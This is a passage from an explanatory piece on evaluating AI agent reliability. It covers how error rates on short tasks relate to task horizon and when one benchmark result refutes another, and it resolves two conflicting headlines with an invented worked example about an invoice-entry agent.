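The table assumes that both systems had the same help. "Did not fall" and "did not rise" mean that the data rule out a worthwhile improvement.

| Errors on short tasks | Horizon | What the result supports |
|---|---|---|
| Fell | Rose | Greater reliability across the tested range. A lower per-step error rate can explain both changes if the new curve also fits pⁿ. |
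| Fell | Did not rise | Greater reliability on short tasks. Something else, such as an output cap or losing track of the task, still limits long ones. |
| Did not fall | Rose | A later breakdown, or better recovery from errors that mostly affect long tasks. The result does not support a lower error rate on short tasks. |
| Did not fall | Did not rise | No worthwhile improvement on this kind of task at these lengths. |

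If the margin of error includes both no change and a worthwhile improvement, the result is undecided and fits none of the rows. Small tests will often give undecided results. Step scores can help explain a result in the first row, since a system may complete more short tasks by making fewer errors or by repairing more of them.

### When one result refutes another

Two results can contradict each other only if they concern the same quantity, system, kind of help, range of task lengths and standard of success. For example, a model can fail at long multiplication on its own but succeed with a calculator. A model's 50% horizon can also double while its 99% horizon stays the same.

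People often use "reliability" to mean different quantities. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on two benchmarks. They ran each task five times, and also reworded the instructions and introduced tool faults. Over 24 months of releases, accuracy rose considerably but reliability improved only slightly. Their measure of reliability deliberately excludes how often an agent succeeds. One component gives full marks for consistency if an agent always succeeds or always fails at a task, and none if it succeeds half the time. An agent that goes from never solving a task to solving it half the time therefore drops from full marks to zero on this component. The finding is compatible with longer horizons or fewer errors per step, but it is a good reason not to infer consistent behaviour from either.

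Two people can apply different standards of success to the same data. In tests by Bjarnason and colleagues, one agent solved 34.4% of tasks on a single attempt, 52.9% at least once in five attempts, and only 15.5% all five times. Which figure matters depends on how the agent is used. According to Princeton University's comment, 90% accuracy may be enough for an assistant whose work a person checks but too low for an agent that acts alone.

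The amount of evidence needed to refute a claim depends on the claim. One verified success refutes the claim that a system can never do a task, but it barely affects the claim that the system usually fails. A test that finds no improvement refutes a claimed improvement only if its margin of error excludes an improvement of the claimed size. A result may also refute a conclusion drawn from a measurement without showing that the measurement was wrong.

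### Two invented headlines

In this invented example, a company releases Alder 2, an agent that enters invoices into a ledger, and two headlines appear in the same week: "Alder 2 cuts bookkeeping errors by 72%" and "Independent test finds no improvement in Alder 2".

The company gave both versions 50 batches of 800 invoices. Alder 1 completed 3 batches without an error (6%), and Alder 2 completed 23 (46%). Applying pⁿ to these completion rates gives error rates of 0.35% and 0.097% per invoice, a drop of 72%. The independent laboratory used 200 batches of 20 invoices. Alder 1 completed 196 without an error, and Alder 2 completed 197. Both teams used the same scaffold, output budget and scoring rule.

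The second result doesn't refute the longer horizon, because the lengths differ by a factor of 40. It also isn't good evidence that reliability on short batches stayed the same. The difference is 0.5 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about −2 to +3 points. Alder 1 failed only 2% of the batches, so even a successor that never failed would improve by only 2 points, which is within that interval.

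The laboratory's result casts doubt on the company's calculation. If Alder 1 got 0.35% of invoices wrong at every length, it should have completed about 186 of the 200 short batches, and the chance of it completing 196 or more would be about 0.2%. But the company's estimate comes from only 50 batches. If the true error rate were at the low end of the estimate's margin of error, the chance would be about 6%, so another test is needed.

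A third team therefore runs both versions on the same batches at four lengths.

| Invoices per batch | Batches per system | Alder 1 completed | Alder 2 completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,000 | 90.5% | 90.9% |
| 200 | 200 | 81% | 82% |
| 400 | 200 | 45% | 67% |
| 800 | 200 | 6% | 46% |

The 50% horizon rises from about 365 invoices for Alder 1 to about 710 for Alder 2. On 100-invoice batches, the implied error rate per invoice is 0.100% for Alder 1 and 0.095% for Alder 2. If the batches are independent, the 95% interval for the change in error rate runs from a 28% decrease to a 27% increase. Even if correlations between batches doubled the variance, the data would exclude a decrease of more than about 36%. This result matches the third row of the outcome table, in which the horizon rose but errors on short tasks did not fall.

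Scores for individual invoices show that the gain came later in the batch. In the 800-invoice batches, Alder 1 made its first error within the first 100 invoices in 20 of 200 runs, and Alder 2 did so in 19. By invoice 400, 90 of Alder 1's runs and 134 of Alder 2's were still free of errors. Of these, 12 of Alder 1's and 92 of Alder 2's finished without an error. The hazard in the second half of the batch was therefore about 0.50% per invoice for Alder 1 and 0.09% for Alder 2.

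The third test shows that the claim of 72% fewer errors isn't true in general, because the same systems under the same conditions showed no such drop on 100-invoice batches. "No improvement" isn't true in general either, because Alder 2 completed far more of the long batches. An accurate headline would be "Alder 2 stays accurate for about twice as many invoices but is no better on small batches".
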